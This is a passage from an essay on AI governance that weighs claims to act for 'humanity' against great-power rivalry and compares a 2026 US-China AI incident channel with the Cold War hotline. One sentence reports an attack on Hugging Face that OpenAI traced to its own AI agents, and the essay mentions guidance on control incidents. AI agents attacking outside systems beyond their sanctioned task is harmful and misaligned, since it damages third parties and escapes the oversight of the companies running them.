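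Hobson and Corry also point out that the term "humanity" obscures how much more some people contribute to global dangers than others, and how much more some would suffer from them. European empires often justified violence in the name of civilisation while refusing to treat the people they conquered as fully human. Whoever defines humanity's interest can present their own interest as everyone's. Hobson and Corry fear that existential security would become the work of "a global security elite" within the existing hierarchy of states.

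Hobson and Corry also worry that officials who claim emergency powers against risks to the whole species could justify watching almost anyone, because such risks can come from almost anywhere. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" considers worldwide surveillance as a way to stop individuals from using a highly destructive technology.

Their argument is conceptual, and they don't show that any body has gained such powers by claiming to speak for humanity. The Baruch Plan still illustrates their concern fairly well. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, offered to save humanity on terms that would have kept it ahead until the plan was complete. The Non-Proliferation Treaty still recognises five states as nuclear powers and forbids its other members from having the weapons. A Chinese state newspaper saw Amodei's plan in much the same way,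 though his concern for humanity may be sincere.

Sears took this criticism seriously. Belfield recalls a conversation in which Sears asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitted that his own work had glossed over differences between people. But if nobody may speak for humanity, the great powers will speak only for themselves. It is more practical to limit the powers of any global body. An agency allowed to inspect large data centres and report what it finds is much less dangerous than one allowed to monitor everybody.

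### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China, the two governments that matter most for AI, made an agreement that gives some idea of which approach is working. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. The United States said both sides had accepted the name, but a Chinese statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The same day, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

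American and Chinese officials had already held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but they issued no joint statement. The new agreement goes further because it includes an emergency communication channel. It still falls well short of what Sears meant by consensus among the great powers, since neither a channel nor a dialogue restricts what anyone may build. Both governments can support it for purely national reasons, because neither wants to mistake an accident involving the other's AI agents for a deliberate attack.

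The Cold War is a close parallel. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after slow communication had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. The hotline was a sensible precaution that benefited everyone, but it did not end the arms race, and the Soviet arsenal grew about tenfold over the next 25 years.

An AI channel also has a weakness that the nuclear hotline did not, because governments controlled their own missiles but private companies run the most advanced American AI systems. After the attack on Hugging Face, an American official could have told Beijing very little until OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. The October guidance on control incidents could help, but companies may ignore it.

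So far the episode fits the argument for national self-protection better than the hope that fear for humanity will override rivalry. Trump was willing to reduce the risk of a misunderstanding but refused to slow down, and he could defend both positions as good for the United States. Cooperation would be more convincing if one government used the channel to report a serious incident that embarrassed one of its own companies.
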